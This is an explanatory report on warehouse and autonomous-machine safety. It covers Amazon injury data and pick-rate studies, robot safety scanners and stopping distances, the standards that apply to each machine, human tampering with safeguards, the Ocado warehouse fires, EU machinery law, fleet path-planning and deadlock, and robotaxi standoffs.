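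The two sides also disagree about which warehouses Amazon should be compared with. Amazon prefers the average for large warehouses and says that the buildings it includes have 1,400 employees on average. The committee objects that only 40% of Amazon's warehouses have more than 1,000 employees and that Amazon employs nearly 80% of workers in warehouses of that size, so its own warehouses largely determine the average. According to The Nation (2024), large warehouses not run by Amazon had 3.8 injuries per 100 workers, and Amazon's rate was 71% higher. Amazon answered that its competitors report their injuries under different codes.

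The Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* (2024) found 6.1 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon warehouses in 2023, compared with 3.0 at other warehouses. The center is a coalition of labour unions that has campaigned against Amazon's working conditions, but it used data that Amazon reported to OSHA. The center's figure for serious injuries at Amazon is close to Amazon's rate for all recordable injuries, so nearly everyone with a recordable injury there seems to have needed time off or lighter duties.

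Comparing Amazon with other companies does not measure the effect of robots, because Amazon also differs in its targets, staff turnover, the goods it handles and perhaps how carefully it records injuries. Its warehouses could be unusually dangerous, as its critics say, even if adding robots made them safer.

### How many picks are too many?

Around 2021, Amazon's Project Elderwand team studied how repeated picking at robotic sites affects workers' lower backs. The team put the upper limit at 1,940 items per worker in a ten-hour shift, including an hour of breaks. Workers were picking 2,398 on average, and more than 3,000 at some sites.

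| | Items per hour | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Project Elderwand's limit | 216 | 17 |
| Average it found | 266 | 14 |
| Target that three workers reported to the committee | 350 | 10 |

The team estimated that its limit would cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. Picks would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. But it also found that every extra 100 items per shift raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, picking 458 fewer items would cut the risk by only 3% or 4%, which still supports slower work but is a much smaller benefit.

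Project Elderwand proposed software that would stop assigning work and require a break when somebody was picking too fast. Amazon tried it in a small preliminary test, then dropped it and did not impose the limit by other means. Amazon says the test showed that the breaks were ineffective. But according to testimony that its lawyers quoted to the committee, the software had failed to enforce the limit. The planned test was also too small to measure injuries, so it could not show whether fewer picks would protect people's backs.

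An earlier Amazon study, Project Soteria, looked at two policies from the COVID-19 pandemic: more time off, and a pause in disciplining people who missed speed requirements. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* says the study linked both policies to lower injury risk and recommended making them permanent, but that Amazon's leaders refused. Amazon replies that its economists found the study flawed. It also points to a Washington State judge who, after six weeks of testimony, dismissed the state's citations because the state had not established that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous. The ruling is a serious setback for the case against Amazon, but it does not prove that the pace is safe.

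Independent evidence linking work pace to injuries is also imperfect. In a University of Illinois Chicago survey, Amazon workers who struggled to keep up were more likely to have been injured (Fortune, 2023). The pace may have caused those injuries, but being injured also makes it harder to keep up. In the same survey, 63% of workers agreed that Amazon had made safety a high priority.

Amazon's main argument is that its deliveries have become faster while its injury rate has fallen. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, not to making people work harder. If so, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast each picker works, and the trend can't show whether faster picking is harmful.

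Changes to the workstation can reduce strain without slowing workers down. Amazon says its software now directs workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height more often, which has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. But cumulative force also depends on the number of picks, so raising the pick target by about 5% would cancel the benefit for the back. George Mason University's account of the Burtch study also recommends rotating tasks and setting realistic targets.

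Regulators can inspect for these risks even when no robot has hit anyone. In August 2026, OSHA extended its warehouse inspection programme for five years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026). Inspectors will look at ergonomic risks as well as forklifts, heat and fire safety.

### What NIOSH wants to know about humanoid robots

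Injury records contain little information about humanoid robots, which companies have only begun to bring into workplaces. On 23 November 2026, NIOSH published a notice asking the public which research on these robots should come first and what prevention work is needed. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the notice contains eight questions and proposes no new rules. Comments are due by 22 February 2027.

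NIOSH asks which tasks humanoid robots could do, which hazards deserve the most attention, and how their benefits and risks compare with those of other robots. It also asks which safety controls and design features should get priority, and what tests would show how safe the robots are in realistic working conditions. Experience with fixed robots may not be enough to answer these questions. A fence around a welding arm works because the arm is bolted in place, but a humanoid may walk on two legs, handle many kinds of object, switch between remote and autonomous operation, and behave differently after a software update.

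Humanoids might also affect workers' trust and workload. A humanoid that unloads a lorry could spare people the heaviest lifting, but it could also injure their backs without touching them if it passes them boxes faster than they can comfortably stack them.

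## How are warehouse robots made to stop for people?

Most mobile warehouse robots use a laser scanner to detect people or objects in their path. When the scanner detects something, a simple safety circuit stops the robot, overriding the navigation software. This is one of several safeguards against collisions and crushing.

### From fences to padlocks

The most reliable protection is to keep people and robots apart. ISO's standard for driverless trucks (2023) defines a "confined zone", enclosed to keep everyone out, and a "restricted zone", enclosed to keep out only unauthorised people. But many autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) share the floor with pickers, so the robots have to detect people themselves.

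A safety scanner sends out pulses of light from a rotating mirror and times their return, which gives the distance to objects at one height. Engineers draw zones within its view. The vehicle slows down and sounds an alert when a person is in the outer warning zone, as the sensor maker IDEC describes in *Smart blind spot safety*. It stops when a person is in the inner zone, called the protective field.

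*Field switching and Personnel detection*, from the robot maker MiR's manual, explains that the robot's protective field grows as the robot speeds up, bends in the direction of a turn and is larger when the robot carries a load. The robot stops for anything wider than about 7 cm in the field. But the field does not account for people's feet, which the robot may run over, so MiR tells sites to have workers wear safety shoes.

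Speed limits add protection where space is tight. Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from a company that sells safety equipment, explains the rules in ISO's truck standard. A vehicle with at least 50 cm of clearance on each side may run at full speed. If the clearance is between 10 and 50 cm, the site must mark the area as a hazard zone, add warnings and limit the vehicle to 1.2 m/s, a slow walking pace.

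The remaining layers bring the robot to a halt and keep it there.

| | What triggers it | What ends it | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | The scanner or another protective device | The field clears, and the robot restarts by itself | A picker crosses the robot's path |
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | A person deliberately restarts the robot | Somebody notices a danger that the robot has not detected |
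| Lockout | A worker cuts the power and attaches a padlock | The same worker removes the padlock | Repairs, cleaning and clearing jams |

MiR's robots restart once the field has been clear for two seconds. Omron, another robot maker, also restores motor power two seconds after a protective stop, but requires somebody to press the "on" button after an emergency stop. The automatic restart saves time when a picker crosses an aisle, but it endangers a technician who reaches under a stopped robot from outside its active field.

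An emergency stop protects the technician better, but a colleague who does not know the technician is there could restart the robot. Only lockout prevents this, which is why its absence matters so much in the maintenance deaths Layne describes. Even cutting the power may not be enough, because a raised load can still fall.

### Why the safety circuit is separate

Navigation software has to recognise objects, predict movement and choose routes. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026), a hazard analysis of a warehouse robot, describes the robot's perception software as a learned model with 180 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can test such a model on every scene the robot might encounter.

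The safety circuit has a much simpler task than the route planner, because it only has to stop the robot if anything is inside the protective field. Engineers can work through the ways the scanner, controller, wiring and brakes might fail, and check that each failure also stops the robot. Because the circuit is separate, the company can also improve the route planner without recertifying the whole safety system.

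Either the planner or the safety circuit can stop the robot, but the planner cannot cancel the safety circuit's stop. In an example from Pilz, a vehicle meets a person in an aisle. If the person is standing in the middle, the vehicle must stop. If the person is near one side, the planner may find a way past with 50 cm to spare, perhaps after slowing down and switching to a smaller protective field. The avoidance software is not safety-rated, so if it steers too close, the person ends up inside the field and the safety circuit stops the vehicle.

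This only works if the circuit selects the right field. A robot that measures its speed wrongly could use a field meant for slower driving, so the speed measurement and the switching between fields are part of the safety system, and Pilz advises sites to verify them.

### What a performance level means

Engineers rate the reliability of a safety function by its performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The standard ISO 13849-1 defines each level by the average rate of dangerous failures, those that would stop the function from working when somebody needs it. The table shows those rates and the minimum levels that Pilz lists for driverless trucks, based on the 2020 edition of ISO's truck standard.

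| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Functions that need at least this level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | |
| b | 3 to 10 | Load handling |
| c | 1 to 3 | Detecting excess speed; manual driving that works only while a button is held |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | Braking control, detecting people, emergency stop |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | |

A fleet of 500 robots running day and night accumulates about 4.4 million operating hours a year. Even at level d, a high rating, the fleet could have between 0.4 and 4.4 dangerous failures of its person detection each year. Most would hurt nobody, because for anyone to be hurt, a person would also have to be in the robot's path before somebody noticed the fault.

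The performance level also doesn't show that the safety function suits the site. If an engineer makes the protective field half a metre too short, the robot will stop too late even if its level d scanner works reliably.

### How far apart must a person and a robot be?

Suppose a person and a robot are heading straight for each other. The person walks at 1.6 m/s and does not react. The robot moves at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to detect the person and start braking, and then brakes to a halt in 0.5 seconds at constant deceleration. The required separation is the sum of four distances:

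1. The person walks for the full 0.7 seconds: 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m.
2. The robot continues at full speed during the reaction time: 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m.
3. While braking, the robot averages half its initial speed: 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 m.
4. A margin covers measurement errors: 0.20 m.

The total is 1.995 m, or about 2 metres, so the robot must detect the person at least that far away to stop before they meet.

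The next table shows how the result changes with speed and load. It assumes that the brakes can supply only a fixed force, so a robot whose load doubles its total weight slows down half as quickly.

| Robot | Braking time | Person walks | Robot travels | Separation, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s, empty | 0.40 s | 0.96 m | 0.48 m | 1.6 m |
| 1.5 m/s, empty | 0.50 s | 1.12 m | 0.68 m | 2.0 m |
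| 2.0 m/s, empty | 0.67 s | 1.39 m | 1.07 m | 2.7 m |
| 1.5 m/s, weight doubled | 1.00 s | 1.92 m | 1.05 m | 3.2 m |
| 2.0 m/s, weight doubled | 1.33 s | 2.45 m | 1.73 m | 4.4 m |

These speeds are realistic, since the robot in the 2026 hazard analysis normally travels at 1.5 to 2.0 m/s. In every row, the person covers more ground than the robot. A heavy load matters so much because it gives the person more time to keep walking.

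### Why a mobile robot's scanner field is smaller

Engineers use the calculation above when a machine must have stopped before an approaching person can reach it, such as a fixed robot arm working without a fence. For mobile robots, SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021) instead bases the length of the protective field mainly on the vehicle's own stopping distance, including the distance it travels while the scanner and controller respond. This method does not include the person's walking speed.

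With the same figures as before, the field would be 0.30 + 0.375 + 0.20 = 0.875 m long, which is enough for the robot to stop for someone standing still. If the person keeps walking towards the robot, the two collide about 0.3 seconds after detection, with the robot still moving at about 1.2 m/s. A warning zone makes a collision less likely and less harmful by slowing the robot earlier, but the design also relies on people not walking into a robot they can see.

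A longer field would protect inattentive people better, but it would also stop the robot for shelves, other robots and people who would not have crossed its path. SICK therefore recommends keeping the field as small as safety allows.

Dust, sparks and vibration can also cause false stops. By default, a safety scanner must detect an object on two successive rotations before it triggers a stop. Engineers can require more rotations to filter out specks of dust, but the scanner then responds more slowly, so its field must be longer. If each rotation took 0.04 seconds, four extra rotations would add 24 cm to the field of a robot moving at 1.5 m/s. SICK, which makes scanners, writes that response times can change the field by 10 metres or more in some cases. A robot moving at 2 m/s would need a response time five seconds longer to add 10 metres, so a change that large can't be typical of warehouse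 robots.

A robot's protective field can't prevent a collision if a person first appears closer than the robot's stopping distance. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s needs 67.5 cm to stop, so it will hit somebody who steps out from behind a rack 50 cm ahead. The site has to slow robots down near blind corners or keep people from stepping out there.

### Which standard applies to which machine?

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
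|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless trucks, including AGVs and AMRs, and the areas they run in | Trucks guided only by rails or other mechanical means, remotely controlled trucks, areas open to the public |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots (Part 1) and their installation (Part 2) | The movement of a vehicle that carries a robot arm |
| R15.08 (United States) | Industrial mobile robots, with separate parts for the manufacturer, the installer and the user | Mostly, workplaces where people have no training in working with the robots |
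| ISO 13850:2015 | The design of emergency stops | Automatic stops |

An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) with a picking arm needs more than one standard because ISO's robot standard excludes hazards from the vehicle's movement (ISO, 2025). Storage-grid robots run on rails, so many of them probably fall outside the truck standard. The truck standard is due for revision, according to its ISO status code.

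According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2025 robot standard requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 version. The 2025 version also adds cybersecurity requirements.

The R15.08 series is the most explicit about who must do what. ANSI, which oversees American standards, lists Part 1 for manufacturers (2020, reaffirmed in 2026), Part 2 for adapting robots to a particular site (2023) and Part 3 for users (2026). Under Part 3, users should manage changes to the robots and their surroundings, according to A3 (2026), the trade association that publishes it. A route that was safe at installation can become dangerous when somebody puts a new rack beside it.

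### Why people defeat safeguards

All these layers depend on the people on site leaving them working. Weatherford describes the temptation to disable them in *Why Safety is a Blind Spot in Warehouse Innovation*, written for Dematic, which sells warehouse automation. In the article's example, a case of frozen cauliflower rice jams the system, the conveyors stop, and after some minutes the urge to get things moving takes over.

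False stops create the same pressure. If dust stops each of 50 robots three times a shift, for two minutes each time, the site loses five robot-hours per shift. A supervisor can recover that time by shrinking the scanner fields, and the change will look harmless because nothing bad will happen on most days.

The best-known figures on bypassed machine safeguards come from German industry rather than warehouses. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines. The accident insurers' announcement, now on the website of their successor DGUV, reported tampering on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, often to simplify or speed up work. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) instead gives about 37% as the share of protective devices. The two measures differ because a machine with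 five guards may have only one disabled.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. A permanently defeated safeguard is especially dangerous because the next worker may not know about it.

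The lower overall figure may reflect a wider mix of industries rather than an improvement since 2006. DGUV describes the earlier study as covering metalworking machines, and the new estimate for wood and metal companies is 39.6%. Still, 57% of respondents believed that the practice had declined over the previous decade. Both surveys rely heavily on estimates, and DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars and social media, so the sample may not be typical.

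Survey respondents most often linked defeated safeguards to troubleshooting (63%), machine setup (52%) and repairs (51%), when a worker may need to watch a machine move at close range. More than half knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the tampering, and 21% had seen a manufacturer's staff do it. Safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. About a quarter of respondents reported an accident caused by a defeated safeguard. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) cites an estimate of roughly 10,000 such injuries a year in the country.

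People may be less inclined to defeat scanners than gates. 15% of respondents thought that people frequently or permanently defeated devices such as light barriers, compared with 45% for movable guards, which get in the way more.

Hofmann (2022) argues in *Playing Dangerously with Fire* that most tampering happens because the protection does not fit the way people have to use the machine. Better discipline alone is therefore unlikely to prevent it. If a technician can find a fault only by watching the robot move, the manufacturer should provide a safe way to watch it, such as a slow mode that works only while the technician holds down a button. Otherwise, the technician may have to choose between leaving the robot broken and disabling its protection.

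### The Andover fire

On 5 February 2019, a fire started in a highly automated warehouse in Andover, England, where the online grocer Ocado used robots on storage grids to pick orders. Staff briefly switched off the sprinklers while they were running. The table is based on the fire service's account in Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019).

| Time | Event |
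|---|---|
| 01:41 | An electrical arc starts a fire while a robot is charging |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire, which the automatic detection system has missed |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers start |
| After 02:26 | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then back on |
| About 02:45 | Staff call the emergency services |

The engineers had tried to deal with the fire themselves, and the call came about an hour after it started. The fire grew significantly while the sprinklers were off. Firefighters from seven services fought it for four days, but the building was a total loss. The BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019) reported that the fire had cost Ocado £100 million and that a robot's plastic lid had caught fire. Ocado removed the lids at its other centres and added smoke detectors and heat sensors.

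It is unclear whether leaving the sprinklers on would have saved the building. The fire service concluded that turning them off was a significant factor in their failure. But the fire had burned for 45 minutes before they started, and the fire service campaigns for sprinklers, so it had some interest in showing that they would have worked. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's later *Presentation* (2019) judged that firefighters could not have prevented a total loss, given the delay and the other contributory factors, but this does not settle what would have happened without those factors.

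The engineers' manual override switched protection off, which is the opposite of what an emergency stop does. Pressing a stop button by mistake usually interrupts work for a few minutes, while turning off a sprinkler by mistake removes protection when people need it. A designer can make stopping easy but put conditions on switching protection off. For example, the sprinklers could restart after a minute unless somebody confirms that the fire is out, and turning them off could alert the fire service.

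People should keep some authority, because the automatic detection system failed and an engineer found the fire. Staff also need to be able to turn off sprinklers that start by accident or keep running after a fire is out.

Ocado's grids were not designed for human access, which protected workers from moving robots but also kept firefighters from reaching the fire deep inside one of them.

### What EU law will require from January 2027

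The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine in the EU, including new ones for autonomous mobile machines.

The machine must send information and alerts to a human supervisor, who can stop and restart it, according to *The new machinery regulation is published* by CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment, says the supervisor must be able to receive this information remotely.

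Restarting a robot remotely could be as dangerous as an automatic restart if a technician is working under it. The regulation therefore allows remote restarting only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. But a camera may not show someone behind the robot, so the supervisor's view cannot replace lockout.

Another requirement, section 1.1.9, covers "protection against corruption". According to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and manufacturers must protect control software against tampering. The machine must also record changes to its safety-related software. This record could show that somebody had shrunk a scanner field through the settings, but not that somebody had wedged a gate open.

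In January 2026, industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to 11 December 2027, when a broader law on digital products takes full effect. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that the requirements are unclear and that the technical standards will arrive too late. The groups represent companies that would have to pay for compliance, but their complaint about timing is reasonable if the standards appear only weeks before the deadline. In June, Conformance's *Cyber threat assessments for machinery* (2026) still said section 1.1.9 would become mandatory in January 2027.

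### Should learned software perform safety functions?

A scanner cannot distinguish a person from a carton, so it stops the robot for both. Software trained on camera images might tell them apart, which could prevent many false stops and reduce the temptation to bypass the scanner. In DGUV's survey, 72% of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards" as a way to prevent tampering, more than chose any other measure. The category includes both cameras that distinguish people from machinery and control systems that detect when somebody has bypassed a safeguard, so the result is not clear evidence of support for trained software.

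Michael Bearman takes the opposite view in *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a July 2026 opinion article in EHS Today. Bearman argues that AI can plan routes, but the system that stops the robot must follow rules engineers can verify, because nobody fully understands how learned software will behave in unusual situations. This advice favours suppliers whose robots already have a separate, certified safety system over those developing AI-based protection.

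Bearman compares a robot's errors to a chatbot's invented facts. The two are only loosely comparable, because software that detects people in images does a different job and engineers can measure how often it misses them. Those misses would have to be very rare. Suppose a site's 50 robots run day and night, and people trigger 100 protective stops a day in total. If learned software could cancel stops that it judged to be false, and it recognised people 99.9% of the time, it would wrongly cancel a stop for a person about once every ten days. That is 83 errors per million robot-hours, while performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The levels were not designed to measure recognition errors, so this comparison is rough, but the software would need to recognise about 99.999% of people to meet that limit.

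The result is very different if the software can only add stops. It could slow the robot when somebody is about to step out from behind a rack, or stop it for a box held out above the scanner's beam. If the software missed a person, the scanner would still work as before. But this arrangement does not reduce false stops and may add some.

The Machinery Regulation allows learned software in safety functions, but an outside body must assess systems whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. In a *Joint industry position*, industry groups asked to delay this rule by at least two years, partly to lower costs. The EU has decided to move the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

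Whether software has a safety function in law depends partly on how its supplier describes it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only for efficiency or convenience does not count. A planner that steers round people to save time could therefore fall outside the stricter rules, even if workers rely on it for their safety.

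## What happens when autonomous machines get in each other's way?

The machines usually stop and block each other until software or a person decides which should move, but sometimes they collide. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on a storage grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), around 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived, and there were no reports of injuries. About 100 firefighters attended, and they took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control.

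According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), less than 1% of the grid was damaged. The company credited its fire precautions with limiting the damage, many of which it had added after a safety review in 2019, the year of the Andover fire. Erith reopened two days later as a delivery depot, and its robots were fulfilling orders again within about a week.

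Full recovery took much longer. In its *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021), Ocado Group said it expected to restore full capacity by the end of November. It estimated that it had lost about 300,000 orders, worth £35 million, because of the disruption by the end of August. The Grocer reported that Erith handled around 150,000 orders a week, so the loss equalled about two weeks of the site's normal output.

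Ocado Group did not explain in either statement why the robots had collided. Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, a magazine article from before the fire, describes how the company kept them apart. A central system directed more than 1,700 robots on each of two grids and cleared each one to move to a particular square. As a robot left a square, it signalled that the square was free. Robots passed one another at 8 m/s with gaps of less than 10 mm. The system communicated with each robot ten times a second, so a robot moving at that speed travelled 80 cm between messages.

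According to Ingenia, this arrangement prevented collisions even if a robot broke down. But it works only if every robot is where the system has recorded it. The software may have cleared two robots for the same square, a robot may have rolled past its square, or a message may have freed a square too early. Each fault needs a different repair, so other companies with storage grids can learn little from Ocado's account, which does not identify the fault. The company also added temporary safety measures at Erith, but the trading statement does not describe them.

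### When one machine stops and the next one doesn't

About five weeks before the Erith fire, a worker at a factory in Grandview, Missouri, was working on a stalled automated guided vehicle (AGV). A second AGV hit the worker's right leg and broke the shin bone, according to the injury report in RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* summarises what is almost certainly the same accident, on 12 June 2021, and adds that the second vehicle's forks struck the worker.

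Locking out the stalled AGV would not have prevented this injury, because a second AGV caused it. When an AGV stalls on its fixed route, the next one will probably arrive at the same spot. Neither account explains why the second AGV failed to stop for the worker. A scanner should have detected the worker, and the site could also have closed that part of the route before anybody started the repair.

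Ocado avoided this problem at Erith by taking faulty robots off the grid for repair. If a machine is too heavy to move, the fleet software can treat the surrounding floor as blocked. It must keep that area closed until the worker confirms the repair is finished, even if the stalled machine starts responding again.

### Finding a plan without conflicts

Fleet software commonly divides the floor into cells and time into steps. In each step, a robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. *Learning to Resolve Conflicts for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Conflict-Based Search* (2020) defines two kinds of conflict between robots' planned paths. In a place conflict, two robots are in one cell at the same time. In a swap conflict, two neighbouring robots exchange cells in a single step, so they would collide even though they never share a cell. The software looks for paths that avoid both kinds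 of conflict and minimise the sum of the steps each robot needs to reach its destination.

Conflict-based search, described in *A Conflict-Based Search Framework for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021), is one way to find such paths. The software finds the first conflict between two paths, then forbids one of the robots to make that move or enter that cell at that time. It can't determine in advance which robot should give way, so it explores both possibilities.

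Suppose a corridor has four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4, and a passing bay beside cell 2. A red robot must go from cell 1 to cell 4, and a blue robot from cell 4 to cell 1.

1. The software plans each path as if the other robot did not exist. Each robot needs three steps, for a total of 6.
2. It finds the first conflict. In the second step, the robots would swap cells 2 and 3.
3. It makes two new plans, one that forbids Red's move and one that forbids Blue's. In each plan, the restricted robot waits for one step, which raises the total to 7. But the robots now meet in cell 2 if Red waits, or in cell 3 if Blue waits.
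4. It splits each of those plans in two again. All four new plans total 8 steps, and three of them still contain a swap. In the fourth, Red enters the bay in its second step, Blue passes, and Red continues to cell 4.
5. It accepts the fourth plan. Every cheaper plan contained a conflict, so no valid plan can take fewer than 8 steps.

Blue could use the bay instead, but Red would have to wait in cell 1 while Blue travelled to the bay, and the total would be 10. Red gives way because the bay is nearer to Red, even if Blue's cargo is less urgent. An operator who cares about urgency would have to give some robots' steps more weight.

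Each conflict splits the search for a plan in two, so ten conflicts in succession could produce 1,024 branches. With hundreds of robots, accepting a good plan often makes more sense than searching for the best one.

The grid also simplifies the robots' shape and timing. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) uses a more detailed check of whether any part of a robot's body would overlap with an obstacle or another robot. In the 8-step plan, Blue enters cell 2 in the same step that Red leaves it. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019) notes that most search-based methods allow this. If Red turned into the bay slightly late, Blue could hit it from behind. Requiring every cell to stand empty for one step between robots would prevent this but raise the lowest possible total from 8 to 11.

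### Deadlock, delays and people

A deadlock occurs when each machine is waiting for another to move, so none of them can. Suppose four robots occupy the four cells of a small square, and each needs the next cell clockwise. They could all advance by moving at once, but if each has to wait until the cell ahead is clear, none will ever move. Because this rule prevents collisions but can cause a deadlock, the software has to keep the fourth robot out of the square or make one robot back away.

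A delay can also create a conflict in a plan that had none. Suppose a picker walks in front of Red in the corridor and triggers a protective stop, so Red leaves cell 1 one step late. If both robots keep to the original plan, they enter cell 2 at the same time. A clearance system like Erith's would prevent the collision by admitting only one of them. But if Blue enters first, Red and Blue face each other in cells 1 and 2, and neither can continue as planned. The software must make a new plan that sends Blue into the bay.

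It could avoid this by keeping the order of the original plan instead of its timing. Blue would then wait in cell 3 until Red had entered the bay, and both would arrive one step late. This works well for short delays, but if Red broke down in cell 2, Blue and any robots behind it would have to wait until somebody moved Red.

Operators of large fleets can expect such delays constantly. If each of 500 robots independently has a 1% chance of an unexpected stop in a given minute, the chance that none stops is only 0.7%. It therefore makes more sense for software to plan a short distance ahead, check where the robots are, and plan again than to calculate a perfect plan for the next hour. When a person enters the area, the software can close the nearby cells and reroute the other robots, while each robot's own safety circuit can still stop it.

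Better planning cannot remove all congestion. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) notes that areas become bottlenecks when many robots or people gather there, while having too few robots leaves orders waiting. Adding robots can therefore slow a warehouse down, particularly if they all need the same aisle.

Amazon had deployed hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots by 2025 and is trying to predict how its fleets will move. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four learned models for doing this. One predicts each robot's next action from its own history and what is happening nearby, while others also use information about the whole floor. Early experiments suggested that larger models and more data would improve the results. Accurate predictions could help the software route robots away from a jam before it forms, but the fleet still needs a planner to decide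 which robot should give way when two are predicted to meet.

### Robotaxis that block one another

A company can give one planner control of all its robots, or switch off one of two conflicting systems, as Uber did with the Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe. But no single controller directs the robotaxis of Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, which now meet on the streets of Austin.

In October 2026, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab got stuck on a narrow street. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, called it the first three-way showdown on film. A Chinese news report based on the video, 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), says the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on between rows of parked cars. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up to make room without clearing the street. The article adds that cars from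 different companies cannot communicate. It doesn't report how the standoff ended.

A Cybercab got stuck again in Austin the following week. Its passenger, Chase Dowling, said a Waymo had turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, while another Waymo came up behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces Dowling's photographs, which show the Cybercab between the two. By this account, the Cybercab was in the correct lane but could not move forward or back.

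Rival machines have also collided or nearly collided. In December 2024, a Waymo and a Serve Robotics pavement delivery robot collided at a Los Angeles junction, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo robo-taxi and sidewalk delivery robot collide in Los Angeles*. In February 2026, a passenger in Austin posted a video and credited a Tesla robotaxi with avoiding a Waymo. Benzinga's *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* reports that the Waymo appeared to cross the yellow lines as it turned onto the road. One car can often prevent a collision without the other's cooperation, as the Tesla did, but two cars that block each other need to make compatible decisions.

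### Why two cautious cars can both wait

Suppose two robotaxis meet on a street with room for only one to pass. Each is programmed to go only if it calculates at least a 99% chance that the other will stay put. Neither calculates a chance that high, because a stationary car may be about to move, so both wait. If both are also programmed to creep forward after three seconds, each detects the other's movement and stops again, and this can repeat indefinitely. Human drivers usually settle who goes first with a wave or a flash of the headlights.

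Banafa, an AI expert quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, said that "in tight spots, too much caution can lead to indecision or minor bumps". The two cars need to behave differently from each other, because if both were made bolder, they might both enter the gap.

A random choice can provide that difference. If two cars each choose at random, with equal probability, whether to go or wait, exactly one goes in half of all attempts. After five attempts, the chance that they are still stuck is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The cars would have to move slowly enough to stop whenever both chose to go. This method fails when one car must reverse to make room but has another right behind it.

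The corridor example suggests that companies can cooperate without being generous. If Red and Blue were rival taxis, Red would need two extra steps whichever of them used the bay, so it would lose nothing by giving way. Blue would save two steps. But Red can choose the bay safely only if its software can predict what Blue will do.

### What rules and messages could change

Right-of-way rules make such predictions easier. At an American four-way stop, the first car to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the left generally gives way to the one on the right. Waymo's cars use the same rule at dark traffic lights. Waymo's lawyer Allison Drutchas told a forum that the lesson of the San Francisco blackout was that the cars should sometimes proceed without a remote worker's answer, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). But when four cars arrive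 at once, each has another on its right, and if all of them follow the rule strictly, they deadlock like the four robots in the square.

The rules are less helpful on a level street narrowed by parked cars, where it may be unclear who should back up. A regulator could require the car nearer to a gap to use it. This would be easy to apply if one car were 5 metres from a gap and the other 40, but at 19 and 20 metres, small measurement errors could lead both cars to reverse or both to wait. The rule would need a tie-breaker, such as giving priority to the car travelling north or east.

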